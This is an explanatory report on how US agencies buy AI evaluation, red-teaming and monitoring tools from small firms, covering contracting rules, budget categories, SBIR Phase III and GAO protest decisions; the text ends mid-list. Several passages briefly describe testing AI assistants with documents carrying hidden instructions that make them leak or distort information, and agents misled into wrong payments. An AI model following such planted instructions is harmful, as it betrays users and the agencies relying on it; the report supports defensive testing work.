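# How governments buy AI safety and evaluation tools from small firms

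## Why a successful trial often does not lead to a purchase

Small specialist firms make many of the tools governments need to check the AI they use. An AI evaluation tool is software or a test set that measures what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, and how it fails. For example, before launching a public chatbot, an agency might ask it two thousand questions about pension rules and compare its replies with the correct answers. Red-teaming means attacking a system, by hand or automatically, to find weaknesses before an adversary exploits them or they cause an accident. A red-teaming tool might give an AI office assistant thousands of documents containing hidden instructions and record each time it follows them. A monitoring tool flags errors, drift or misuse while a system is in use. It might detect a slow loss of accuracy in a model that reads satellite photographs once snow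 covers the ground.

The natural users are government test offices, cybersecurity teams and the units that run AI systems day to day. In the United States, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defense and intelligence agencies to test and verify the AI they adopt. It proposes joint red-team exercises with companies and requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines partly as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. It makes all of this subject to funding from Congress.

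A government office can run a trial of a small firm's tool, like the result, and still buy nothing. Most of the evidence on why this happens concerns defense technology in general. AI evaluation tools go through the same budget and contracting systems, so the same explanation probably applies to them, though figures from weapons programs need more care when applied to AI tools.

### A trial that goes well

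An imaginary five-person firm makes a red-teaming tool. Its founder meets an engineer at a conference who works for a military command where staff have started using an AI assistant to summarize intelligence reports. The engineer worries that those reports could contain hidden instructions, likes the firm's demonstration, and finds research money for a six-month trial. The firm tests a copy of the assistant on an isolated network, using made-up reports. In May 2027 it hands over a list of forty ways to make the assistant leak or distort what it reads, and the engineer's team blocks most of them.

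A tool that has succeeded in a trial is already well developed by the usual measure. The US Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, rates new technology by technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for an idea to 9 for something already in successful use. A prototype that works in a realistic setting is at about level 6. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) cites an estimate that taking a defense component from level 3 to level 6 costs about $20 million and takes five years. A software tool should need far less of both. But the scale measures only the technology. A tool can reach level 6 or 7 when nobody has officially asked for it, no official is allowed to simply order it from the firm, it isn't approved to run on any network, and no budget includes it.

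### Requirement, competition and security approval

The engineer now wants to buy, but the first obstacle is the lack of a requirement, an official statement that the military needs this kind of capability. Program offices, which manage purchases and the money for them, base what they buy on these statements. The planners who drew up the command's systems years ago had no reason to write one about attacks on language models. In *Defense Acquisition Reform*, her June 2025 testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, Shelby Oakley described a department that fixes its requirements years before delivery and then builds to them while technology moves on. Her evidence came from major weapons programs, which take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. A software subscription is much smaller, but it needs the attention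 of offices that plan this way.

In November 2025 the defense secretary ordered the abolition of the department's central system for setting requirements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), published the following June, reported that it was too soon for tangible results. Congress's budget writers backed the reform but worried that decisions from the top might stifle ideas from lower levels, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD’s acquisition reform agenda* (2026). The red-teaming tool is one such idea. The presidential memorandum helps the engineer argue for it, but doesn't specify a particular tool, quantity or user.

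Even if the command writes the need down, the engineer cannot place the order, because only a contracting officer can commit the government to a purchase. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires federal agencies to let all qualified firms bid. It allows exceptions, for instance for urgent needs or for products that only one firm can supply, but the officer has to justify an exception in writing. The rules are lighter for small purchases.

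Agencies have sound reasons to hold a new competition by default after a trial, and these apply with some force to AI testing, though a small firm that has just proved its product tends to find this absurd. The trial showed that the tool finds weaknesses, but not whether a rival's tool would have found more of them, or the same ones at half the price. An engineer who has worked with one supplier for six months is poorly placed to judge. A sole-source award, a contract given to one chosen supplier without a new competition, therefore risks overpayment and favoritism. It can also leave an agency dependent on one firm, a danger criticized in the White House memorandum. A rival that thinks the award is improper can protest to GAO, and the protest usually stops the work until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days.

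Congress also favors competition when it adds money of its own. The statement accompanying the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* directs that such increases be awarded by competition or go to programs that have won competitions before. A sympathetic legislator who adds a million dollars for AI red-teaming therefore cannot count on the five-person firm receiving it. The firm would have to bid for work that its own trial helped the government describe, perhaps against a large contractor with a dedicated bid-writing department.

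Next, a senior official has to sign an authority to operate before the software can run on a government network. This is a formal decision to accept the risk, made after reviewing the software's safeguards, documents and test results. The trial avoided this step because it ran on an isolated network with invented data, but daily use involves the real network and real intelligence reports. The review can take months and takes up staff time that a small firm may not yet have a contract to cover. The firm can hardly begin the process without a government office that wants the software installed. Approval in one part of government also doesn't bind another, whose own official may accept the earlier review or ask for more. A red-teaming tool is especially awkward to approve because it contains a library of attacks, needs close access to the system it tests, and behaves on the network much as an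 intruder would.

### Two kinds of money and the gap between them

Congress gives DOD separate sums for research and development, for procurement (buying finished equipment) and for operation and maintenance (running things day to day). Officials call these categories "colors of money", and spending one on another's purpose can break the law. The engineer paid for the trial with research money, which the command cannot simply keep using to pay for the tool once it is part of the command's routine.

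Keeping budget categories separate helps Congress ensure that money is spent on the purpose it was voted for. Controls also apply within each category. Under the 2026 rules, DOD needs advance approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less, into or out of a research or procurement budget line. On a $4 million line the limit is $800,000, so moving money to buy even a cheap tool can require approval.

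The budget categories evolved around hardware, where it is fairly clear when development ends and maintenance begins. The distinction is less clear for software. The Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) explains that operating money has traditionally paid for fixing code and research money for adding new capabilities, and that programs lose time working out which is which. The problem is probably worst for red-teaming tools, because when a firm adds a newly invented attack on language models to its tool, the update could count as either a fix or a new capability.

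DOD asked Congress to let any of the three categories pay for the whole life of a piece of software. In January 2026 the budget writers of both chambers declined, writing that they had seen "no new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for merging the categories. They told the department to make full use of the flexibility it had. Federal News Network reports that DOD had run several pilot projects on the idea but had not produced enough data to persuade the budget writers. Their complaint about the evidence seems fair, but declining the request does not solve the software problem.

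The budget calendar can also delay a purchase after a successful trial. DOD's yearly budget cycle consists of planning, programming (drawing up a five-year spending plan), budgeting and execution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the money is to be spent. The department usually sends its figures to the White House budget office in December, and the president's request reaches Congress in February for a fiscal year that starts in October. Arun Seraphin, in *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*, calls finding money for most new ideas "essentially a two-year effort".

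The imaginary firm's trial ends in May 2027, when the request for fiscal year 2028 is already with Congress. If somebody gets the tool into the plan for 2029 before it closes, money can arrive in October 2028, 17 months after the trial. Otherwise, it can arrive in October 2029, 29 months after the trial. Employing five people at, say, $200,000 a year each would cost the firm about $1.4 million over the shorter wait.

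Money for a new project may also well arrive later than October. When Congress has not agreed a budget in time, it passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending. Stopgaps generally forbid new projects, according to the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to study the budget cycle. A stopgap text for fiscal year 2026, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, bars using its money to start anything that had no funding in 2025. The final 2026 defense bill appeared only in January, more than three months into the fiscal year. Waiting for the money also delays other steps, because an agency cannot invite bids until it has funding, according to George Mason University's *Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death*.

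People in the field call the gap between prototype and production the "valley of death" (Defense One, 2023). Research money has run out, purchase money has not come, and a firm without other customers may not last. There may be a second valley after production. Brian Katz, who works at a defense technology company, argues in *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, that many firms now reach production but then depend on purchases renewed a year at a time, without ever entering the five-year plan. He is writing about companies with sales in the tens of millions of dollars, whereas the first valley is the main concern for a firm of five people.

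### The transition sponsor

A tool needs a sponsor inside government to move from government-funded development to government use, a step called "transition". The transition sponsor is the official or office that needs the tool and commits to finding money to buy and run it after the trial.

The engineer is a technical contact who understands and likes the tool but controls no budget beyond the trial, and so is not a sponsor. Small firms can easily confuse the two, since the technical contact answers their emails and praises their work. Katz describes the same split at a larger scale. Operational commands can show that a product works and pay for limited use, but they rarely control the long-term budget lines. The program offices that do control them have reasons to protect their existing projects. The Pentagon's research leadership cannot easily step in either. GAO has found that its research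 and engineering office has no legal authority to certify the military departments' budgets, so the office has limited means of making a department pay for a promising tool.

In the example, the most likely sponsor is the program office that maintains the AI assistant. A sponsor helps most by committing at the start of a trial. Defense One cites a GAO finding that buyers and users can help a project get from trial to purchase by endorsing it early and setting measurable goals. If the program office committed in the first month, the firm would know how many planted weaknesses its tool had to find, the security review could begin during the trial, and the office could include money for the tool in its next five-year plan before the list of forty flaws existed. But the office would have to set aside money for a tool that might fail. GAO criticizes DOD for doing this in weapons programs, where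 the budget process requires long-range commitments before anyone fully understands what the money will buy. The same objection applies to a small software tool, though much less is at stake.

### Four contract routes

An agency that wants the tool can reach the firm by several kinds of contract.

- Staged research contracts pay for a feasibility study and then a prototype. The main US version, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), also lets agencies buy follow-on work from the same firm without a new competition.
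- Prototype agreements, which US law calls other transaction agreements, are exempt from most standard procurement rules and can lead straight to production if the agency held a competition for the prototype. At the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, about half the projects that had completed a prototype had reached a production contract by the end of fiscal year 2023, Oakley testified.
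- Pre-agreed supplier lists settle terms with a group of vetted firms in advance. An agency can then order quickly from any firm on the list, but it need not order anything.
- Ordinary service contracts pay a firm to do the testing itself, or let a large contractor that already runs the agency's systems bring the small firm in as a subcontractor.

All four concern who may sell to the government and on what terms. None provides a budget for the purchase or replaces the security approval.

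The imaginary firm would most plausibly reach daily use by the last route, as a subcontractor paid from operating money to test the assistant every month. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that DOD uses operating money to pay for most of the AI software its commands already use. He discloses that his company sells such software and wants Congress to fund more of it. A separate software budget exists, he writes, but only as a limited pilot. Operating money is quicker to get than a new budget line. Most of it expires each September, so a command may have some left over that it needs to spend, but it also has to find money for the red-teaming tool again every October. The same accounts pay for training and repairs, and in 2026 the cost of the war with Iran drained them. The emergency request that the White House sent to Congress that June included no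 dedicated money for AI software.

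## The right to buy from an SBIR firm without a new competition

The engineer in the example could have avoided one obstacle, the new competition, by paying for the trial through SBIR, the staged research program for small firms. Any federal agency may then buy follow-on work from the firm without inviting rivals to bid, with no limit on the amount. Agencies can often decline to do so, but the right is valuable enough that large contractors have started buying small firms to get it.

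### From feasibility study to purchase

Agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research must reserve at least 3.2 percent of that spending for SBIR. The Small Business Administration sets the program's rules in its *SBIR/STTR Policy Directive* (2019), which also covers STTR, a smaller related program for firms that work with research institutions. The lawyers John Prairie and Scott Nuzum, writing in *Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report* (2025), put SBIR spending at over $3 billion a year across 11 agencies.

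Only for-profit US businesses can apply. According to the program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they may have no more than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and must be more than half owned by US citizens, permanent residents or small firms that such people own. The ownership rule can exclude an AI start-up that has sold most of its shares to investors. Agencies may admit firms in which several venture funds together hold a majority, as long as no single fund does, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?* But an agency that does this can spend only a limited share of its SBIR money on such firms (15 percent for DOD).

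In Phase I, small firms compete for money to find out whether an idea can work. The agency publishes topics and judges proposals on technical merit, feasibility and commercial promise. It may fund several approaches to the same problem. Each winner delivers a feasibility study and sometimes a proposal for Phase II, in which it develops the idea, typically into a prototype. Phase II is normally open only to firms that have won a Phase I award, though DOD can skip Phase I for a firm that has already shown feasibility in another way. A Phase II proposal must include a plan for selling the result that covers the customers, the competition and the source of Phase III money. The firm must do at least two-thirds of the Phase I work and at least half of the Phase II work itself.

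The guideline ceilings are $323,090 for Phase I and $2,153,927 for Phase II, according to OpenGrants. Some agencies pay less. In April, Military Aerospace's *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026) reported that NASA had raised its maximums by 50 percent, to $225,000 and $1,275,000. For the imaginary five-person firm, with salaries of $1 million a year, the largest ordinary Phase I award would cover salaries for just under four months and the largest Phase II award for a little over two years. The firm would also have to pay salaries during the wait between the two awards. Most agencies aim to issue an award within 180 days of the proposal deadline.

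Phase III has no dollar limit because the buyer cannot use SBIR money for it. The buyer pays from its ordinary research, procurement or operating budget, or private customers and investors pay.

### What Phase III allows

The SBIR statute, section 638 of title 15 of the US Code, defines Phase III as work that "derives from, extends, or completes" earlier SBIR work. It can consist of more research, a finished product, a service or a mixture. The Small Business Administration's directive sets no limit on the number, length or value of Phase III awards, and no deadline for making one. A firm needs only a Phase I award to qualify. The buyer need not be the agency that paid for the original research, as the Department of Energy's *Phase III Awards* (2024) confirms. A firm that has outgrown the 500-employee limit can still receive Phase III awards. So a firm that tested chatbots for the Department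 of Energy under an SBIR award in 2024 could sell the Navy a product derived from that work in 2034.

A subcontract can also be a Phase III award. This matters to the imaginary firm because its most plausible route into daily use was a subcontract with the company that runs the command's systems. The statute's instruction to prefer the original SBIR firm applies to federal prime contractors as well as agencies.

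The law treats the competitions for Phases I and II as satisfying the Competition in Contracting Act, so the agency doesn't have to hold another. If the agency needs a written justification, the contracting officer can simply state that the award is for Phase III work and cite the statute. The agency doesn't have to advertise the purchase in advance either.

The government can buy without a new competition partly because reviewers have already chosen the firm on merit and the government has already paid to reduce the technical risk. The Small Business Administration gives a commercial reason in a notice amending its directive, *Small Business Innovation Research Program and Small Business Technology Transfer Program Policy* (2020). It considers the prospect of follow-on work without competition, together with protected data, a central incentive for small firms to do risky early research.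 It also sees this combination as an advantage over larger rivals that might otherwise take the market.

The earlier SBIR competition is a poor substitute for a new one in some respects. Large companies could not enter it, reviewers compared research proposals rather than finished products, and nobody had to quote a price for the eventual product. The problem is worse for AI testing tools because attacks on language models go out of date quickly, so a firm's win in 2024 is weak evidence that its tool is the best available in 2027.

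The data protection lasts at least 20 years from the date of the award. During that time the government may run and modify software the firm developed under the award, and may pass it to another agency after notifying the firm. The government may not disclose the software for procurement or commercial purposes without the firm's written permission. Support contractors can see the software if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Data the firm produces under a later Phase III award has its own 20-year protection period, so the newest parts of a tool can stay protected for as long as the contracts continue.

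An AI test set gets slightly weaker protection than the program that runs it, because the directive counts a database as technical data, which the government may show to outside evaluators under a nondisclosure agreement. A firm may reasonably worry about this, since a test set loses much of its value once a developer can train a model on the questions. The firm must also label what it delivers, because the government gets unlimited rights in unlabeled data and could give an unlabeled library of attacks to a competitor.

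### Digital Force: how much of a purchase must come from SBIR work

These rules depend mostly on the phrase "derives from", but neither the statute nor the directive explains precisely what it covers. GAO's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025) shows how broadly an agency can interpret the phrase.

The Air Force wanted a portable surveillance system for guarding remote bases. In 2023 it had bought an earlier version from Digital Force, a San Diego firm, through a sole-source contract. Fourteen companies answered its first public request for information about the new version, and ten answered its second. But in August 2024 the Air Force decided against a competition and invited Anduril and Clear Align to make separate Phase III offers for the same system. After Digital Force protested, the Air Force withdrew both invitations and chose to deal with Clear Align alone, and Digital Force protested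 again.

Clear Align's connection with SBIR came through the infrared camera in its surveillance systems. Another firm, Computer Optics, had held two SBIR Phase II contracts, dated to 2002 and 2008 by their contract numbers. It used them to develop ways of polishing and coating infrared lenses, and a design for smaller, cheaper optics that would perform well across a wide range of temperatures. Clear Align bought Computer Optics' assets in 2013 and later used these results in its own camera, which made up 32 percent of the cost of each surveillance system. Much of the rest of the system, including a laptop, radios and a mast, was ordinary commercial equipment.

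Digital Force argued that the Air Force had written its requirement without reference to any SBIR research, so the requirement could not derive from such research. The Air Force agreed that it had written the requirement that way but rejected the conclusion, and GAO sided with the Air Force. The statute refers to "work" that derives from earlier efforts, and GAO took this to mean what the supplier will deliver, not the buyer's description of its need.

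Digital Force also objected to buying a whole system because one component came from SBIR work. It argued that a large contractor could then buy the rights to the camera, install it on a C-40 transport aircraft and receive a sole-source contract to expand the Air Force's C-40 fleet. GAO found no rule that everything in a Phase III purchase must come from SBIR work. It thought the aircraft example was different because a camera is reasonably related to the purpose of a surveillance system, but it did not say how close the relation has to be.

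GAO reviewed whether the Air Force had reasonably concluded that the camera derived from the old research, rather than deciding that itself. It found sufficient support in the original contracts, Clear Align's explanation and a written Air Force analysis of the connection. Digital Force complained that the Air Force had accepted Clear Align's account without checking it and could have had engineers examine the camera, but it could not identify any law requiring such an examination. GAO denied the protest in May 2025.

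The ruling makes sense as a reading of the statute, but it is harder to defend as a way of choosing a surveillance system. Lens research from two decades earlier let the government skip a competition that several companies were ready to enter.

### G2 Ops: when an agency must choose the SBIR firm

The Air Force wanted to use Phase III. A small firm is in a much weaker position when the agency doesn't.

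The rules strongly protect the firm, but the Small Business Administration has limited power to enforce them. The statute tells agencies to make Phase III awards to the firms that developed the technology "to the greatest extent practicable". Under the administration's directive, an agency that wants the technology must negotiate with the firm in good faith and check whether it is available, capable and willing. If a direct award is practicable, the agency has to make it. If the agency plans to give the work to someone else, it must first send the administration its reasons. The administration then has five business days to announce an appeal, which normally stops the award. But the head of the agency's own contracting organization decides the appeal, and after that the administration can do little except report the case to Congress.

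All of this depends on whether the agency is pursuing the firm's technology, which was the issue in GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026). G2 Ops, a small firm in Virginia Beach, had held a Phase III contract with the Naval Sea Systems Command since May 2021. The contract covered its technology for making systems resistant to cyberattack and general support for the command's cloud computing. In September 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, buying on the command's behalf, gave Amazon Web Services a sole-source order to move the command's systems to a new cloud called Bluewater. The agency expected the order to be worth about $75.7 million.

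G2 Ops argued that the order used technology it had developed under SBIR, so the work had to go to G2 Ops. The Navy program's deputy chief information officer replied that the firm's SBIR technology consisted of modeling techniques, automated documentation and risk analysis, and that nothing in Bluewater or in Amazon's order used any of it. The Navy had also paid G2 Ops through an SBIR contract to support the old cloud, but that support was not SBIR technology.

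G2 Ops responded that Bluewater had no authority to operate and was not yet a working system, so the Navy must still be relying on the old environment. GAO saw no evidence that Bluewater lacked approval, and added that even if Bluewater were unfinished, that would not show that Amazon's work used G2 Ops's technology. G2 Ops had described its past work at length without identifying the SBIR technology that the new order called for. GAO denied this part of the protest in February 2026, holding that the duty to prefer an SBIR firm applies only when an agency seeks the specific technology that the firm developed under its awards.

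G2 Ops also challenged the agency's reasons for choosing Amazon without competition. GAO dismissed that complaint without considering its merits, because the order fell under a larger contract that only a few cloud companies hold, and G2 Ops was not one of them.

An agency that wants to make a Phase III award therefore faces a more lenient test than a firm that demands one. In earlier cases brought by firms demanding awards, GAO had asked whether the new requirement incorporated "original concepts, findings, ideas, or research results" from SBIR work. In Digital Force, it declined to hold the Air Force to that test. This difference can hurt a small firm. The Navy was willing to include general cloud support in G2 Ops' Phase III contract, but doing that work gave the firm no claim to the next round of cloud work.

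### Testing tools that change their target

Neither case concerned AI evaluation, and software is harder to trace than a camera. Suppose that in 2023 a small firm used a Phase II award to build a test harness, a program that runs tests automatically, for a vision model that identifies trucks in drone photographs. The harness adds haze, tilts the picture or hides part of the truck, then records the model's mistakes. A search method picks each new alteration to find the smallest change that causes a mistake. By 2027 the agency needs to test language-model agents that read invoices and approve payments. The firm's new harness alters the invoices and records when an agent pays the wrong person.

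The new harness very probably qualifies if it uses the same search method to choose changes to words instead of pixels, because the method resulted from the SBIR work and is central to the new product. If the agency wants this particular method, the firm might even meet the stricter test that GAO applies to firms demanding awards.

If the firm has replaced the search method and kept only the screens and the system for storing results, the case for an award without a new competition is much weaker. SBIR funded the parts that remain, and GAO has not required the whole product to derive from SBIR. But those parts contribute little to finding an agent's mistakes. An agency could try to justify the award, but a rival would have a reasonable argument against it.

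The claim that a product derives from an earlier SBIR award should fail if the product keeps only the general idea of altering an input slightly to see whether the output changes, because researchers were doing this long before 2023. The staff's experience is harder to judge. Clear Align relied partly on polishing techniques and engineering principles, so know-how can count if it was recorded in the SBIR project. But it would be a considerable stretch to say that anything the same engineers build later derives from their earlier award.

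Test sets raise the same problem. A firm that wrote 500 questions about pension rules under Phase I and later adds 5,000 more is plainly extending its work. If it writes a new set about tax law, the questions are new, but a documented method for generating and grading them could link them to the earlier work. A firm that expects to claim such a link should keep the dated history of its code and test sets, which would be better evidence of what it carried over than a paragraph written years later for a proposal.

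Even a well-documented link does not oblige an agency to buy. If the command asks for any tool that can find hidden-instruction attacks, and not for the firm's specific technology, the firm has to compete. Under the Department of Energy's guidance, the preference does not apply to a competition that leaves the technical solution open. The engineer who wants the tool from the trial would have to persuade the contracting officer that the command needs that particular tool rather than any similar one.

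### When a larger company buys the firm

A company of any size can receive a Phase III award, so the right can remain valuable after a takeover. Prairie and Nuzum, of the law firm Wiley Rein, describe large contractors buying SBIR firms, sometimes years after the research ended, and using the old awards to get sole-source contracts. Some buy only the assets connected with an award. The lawyers admit that good data are scarce because many of these deals are private, and their evidence for a trend is largely anecdotal.

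The Small Business Administration accepts the practice. Under its 2020 notice, a company can succeed to an SBIR firm's position by acquiring all of the firm's assets, or all the assets the firm used in performing the award. If the SBIR work is complete, the government doesn't have to approve a formal transfer of the old contract. GAO has pointed out that the later directive recognizes successors without defining them. In Digital Force, a purchase agreement that covered all the intellectual property used in Computer Optics' business was enough. By the same reasoning, an AI company that hires a testing firm's staff but only licenses its software would probably not become its successor.

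The administration argues that a small firm would attract less investment if it lost its SBIR rights when sold. This is plausible, particularly for start-ups whose investors expect to be paid through a sale. But letting the rights survive a sale means that a large company can buy a small firm and receive contracts without a new competition, based on an earlier one that the large company was too big to enter.

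The statute may not allow a successor to use the original firm's SBIR rights. One passage permits a Phase III agreement with "that business concern", meaning the firm that received the Phase II award. Digital Force argued that this excludes successors, but raised the point too late for GAO to consider it. Prairie and Nuzum regard the question as open, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A company that pays extra for a testing firm's SBIR rights therefore takes some legal risk.

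Larger companies have bought several well-known AI testing firms. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and F5, which sells products for managing and protecting web applications, bought CalypsoAI. The buyers could claim Phase III rights only for SBIR work that the firms had done, and only if the purchase included the necessary assets.

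These buyers mainly sell networking and security products, not large AI models, so they would grade their own models less often than OpenAI or Google would. They still have a stake in the results, because a company that sells a filter against attacks on chatbots gains when its testing division finds many such attacks, especially the kinds its filter stops. Cisco has also released its own language model for security work.

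A testing firm that belongs to an AI vendor isn't independent when it evaluates that vendor's models, even if its staff are honest. It also has a conflict of interest when it tests a competitor's models, because its parent company could learn about their weaknesses before the public does. These conflicts are less serious if the agency runs the software itself, inspects how it scores answers and supplies its own test cases. SBIR data rights help because they let the government modify software that a firm developed under an award, but they help much less if the agency is only buying the results of an evaluation by the vendor's employees.

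The successor rules don't address any of this. In Digital Force, GAO asked who owned the assets, which was natural because the product was a camera. Separate federal rules on organizational conflicts of interest restrict contractors from evaluating their own products, and those rules still apply under a Phase III award. The directive limits the preference to awards consistent with the agency's mission, so an agency could also refuse to prefer a vendor-owned tester on the ground that its mission requires an outside judgment.

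### Price, lock-in and stretched claims

The most obvious concern critics raise about sole-source awards is price. In Digital Force, the Air Force knew of many interested suppliers and could probably have obtained competing offers. It also classed Clear Align's system as a commercial product, which generally exempts a supplier from certifying its costs. The contracting officer must still determine that the price is fair and reasonable. That is fairly easy for a red-teaming subscription that banks also buy, but much harder for a tool that runs only on classified networks and has one customer.

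Neither GAO decision examined whether Phase III buyers pay too much, and DOD's patchy records of these awards make it difficult for anyone else to find out. This concern can be exaggerated for small purchases. Holding a competition for a $200,000 subscription could easily cost more than it saves, because it takes months of officials' time and several firms have to write bids. That argument hardly applies to an award worth tens of millions of dollars.

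Lock-in is a danger because the government cannot show a firm's protected code to a rival and ask for a compatible replacement. Switching also becomes more expensive as an agency accumulates test results in one firm's format. However, the Small Business Administration's directive gives the government unlimited rights in information about what the software does and the performance it must achieve, though not in the source code or algorithms. An agency can use that information to invite other firms to build something equivalent, and it can keep Phase III contracts short. Lock-in also occurs outside SBIR. In the G2 Ops case, the agency justified its order to Amazon partly by estimating that moving to another cloud provider would cost $75 million and cause at least three years of delay.

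Stretched claims that a product derives from SBIR work are a more serious problem for AI testing, because nearly every AI system needs testing and monitoring. A large contractor could buy a small monitoring firm, build its SBIR-funded tool into a $50 million AI assistant and offer the whole assistant as a Phase III purchase. The tool would be far more closely related to the assistant's purpose than a camera is to a transport plane's. An agency that prepared its file carefully might well defeat a protest against the purchase.

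A rule that SBIR work must account for most of the price would prevent this. But it would also exclude the five-person firm if its $100,000 tool had to come with $300,000 of ordinary servers to be usable on an isolated network. A better safeguard might be to let an agency include ordinary equipment that the tool needs in order to work, such as the servers, but require a competition for anything that could stand on its own, such as the AI assistant.

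Congress has been more concerned that contracting officers don't know how to use Phase III. The *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), which renewed the program, requires training for them, model contracts, and standard clauses explaining what evidence a firm should provide to show that it qualifies. Those clauses could make weak claims easier to spot, but the provisions don't require any minimum share of a purchase to come from SBIR work.

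## The 2026 SBIR law and its demand for a committed buyer

A firm has the right to a sole-source follow-on contract only if it has already won an SBIR award. The program's legal authority expired on September 30, 2025, and agencies could not make new awards for more than six months. On April 13, 2026, President Trump signed the Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act, which restored the program until September 30, 2031. The act also created awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award. At DOD, a firm can get one of these new awards only if a senior official has committed to putting its technology in the budget plan.

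### Six months without new awards

Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of the Senate Small Business Committee, refused to renew SBIR without reforms. She wanted to cap each company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million, limit how many proposals it could submit, and screen applicants more strictly for ties to China. Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to extend the program unchanged for a year while they negotiated. The compromise kept the screening and a looser limit on proposals but dropped the lifetime cap, according to *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026). Erin Neal, a consultant to SBIR firms, told Zhang that the senators may have settled because DOD had begun threatening to spend its SBIR money on other things.

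During the lapse, agencies stopped inviting proposals and making new awards. Existing awards remained valid, as AFWERX, the office that runs the Air Force's SBIR program, told firms at the time. A firm already building a prototype could therefore finish it, but one that had just completed a feasibility study could not move on to Phase II. The lapse tied up billions of dollars in new research money, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The act lets agencies spend in fiscal year 2027 any SBIR funds they had left at the end of 2026, so they did not necessarily lose this money.

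Small firms found the delay harder to absorb. DOD had 91 topics ready when the program returned, according to the Department of War's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026). But the first new Air Force topics did not open for proposals until May 6 (AFWERX, *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward*, 2026). If the imaginary five-person firm had planned to bid in October 2025, it would have paid almost $600,000 in salaries while it waited seven months.

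In March, Neal described her clients as "running on fumes". The products they supply to DOD and NASA often have no obvious commercial market, and other defense funding tends to require more mature technology. Evidence of harm to small AI firms in particular is lacking. A firm whose red-teaming tool ran only on classified networks would have been in much the same position as Neal's clients, while a firm that also sold its tool to banks would have had other income.

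### Matching money as a sign of demand

Senator Joni Ernst's staff modeled the new awards on the Air Force's Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI) program, according to her office's *INNOVATE Act Section by Section*, which explains an earlier version of the bill. Dan Berkenstock, who sits on the board of a company that received a STRATFI award, recounts the program's history in the Stanford Space Law Society's *Legal Origins of the Strategic Funding Increase Program*.

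In 2019 a Phase II award could not exceed $1.5 million without a waiver from the Small Business Administration (SBA). That was often too little to turn a prototype into something the Air Force could use, and Air Force program officials were reluctant to pay for development that Congress had not funded. The Air Force asked the SBA to routinely grant waivers for a second, much larger Phase II award if other government offices and private investors also put in money. They agreed on a limit of $15 million, more than five times the average for the large awards of earlier years.

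A STRATFI award now provides $3 million to $15 million of SBIR money over up to four years, alongside $6 million to $45 million from other government budgets and private investors, according to AFWERX's *Get Funded*. A smaller version, the Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI), provides $375,000 to $2 million over up to two years and requires equal matching funds.

The match is supposed to show that somebody wants the product. A government office can write a letter of support for free, but if it has to contribute from its own budget, it must want the tool more than something else it could buy. Private investors stand to lose money if the firm finds no customers. According to AFWERX's *Sequential Opportunities*, only a government contact may submit the application, so the firm also needs an ally in government before it can apply.

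Private money is the weaker evidence of the two. Investors may expect the firm to sell mainly to companies, or they may be investing because the government has just backed it, in which case their money is poor evidence that the award was a good idea. The director of SpaceWERX, which runs these programs for the Space Force, has described STRATFI as a way to signal demand to private investors. Yet private money was the largest part of the Space Force's 2024 round. The U.S. Space Force's *SpaceWERX announces Program Year 24.2 STRATFI selections at Fed Supernova* lists $217 million from private sources, $155 million from other government budgets and $146 million from SBIR and STTR.

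AFWERX reports that 84 percent of STRATFI companies and 69 percent of TACFI companies have "transitioned to Phase III". Since Phase III includes commercial sales, a company might count toward these figures without any military unit using its product. AFWERX does not specify how large a contract has to be to count, or whether the government's matching funds count as Phase III money.

Even with a stricter definition, the percentages would not show that the awards caused the sales, because a firm with a government office ready to pay half the cost already has better prospects than most. To measure the effect of the extra money, AFWERX would need to compare these firms with similar ones that found matching funds but received no award.

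By Berkenstock's count, the Air Force and Space Force made more than 65 STRATFI awards between 2019 and 2024, averaging about $10 million of SBIR money each. More than 58 percent went to companies backed by venture capital. The program has continued under the new law. In August 2026, SpaceWERX selected 11 companies for packages worth a total of $562.5 million, including $245 million of private money, according to Payload's *SpaceWERX Announces 2026 STRATFI Awardees* (2026). Most of the companies make space hardware or provide satellite services. Method Security, which sells security products to military cyber operators, is probably the closest to AI testing. All 11 companies still had to agree on contract terms.

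### Strategic breakthrough awards

The new law extends the idea beyond the Air Force. It lets any agency that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR make strategic breakthrough awards without asking the Small Business Administration for a waiver. A firm can receive up to $30 million, all at once or in stages as it reaches milestones, for a project lasting no more than 48 months. The agency has 90 days from receiving the proposal to finalize the contract.

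The firm must match the whole award with private capital, government money from outside SBIR and STTR Phases I and II, or both. The matching money must be new and tied to the award. The Navy's SBIR director points out in the Department of the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter 2026 Spring Edition* (2026) that a firm cannot count $10 million it raised from investors last year. The firm must also use market research to show that its technology is an effective solution.

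DOD applicants have to meet further conditions:

- The technology must be sufficiently mature and meet a high-priority military need.
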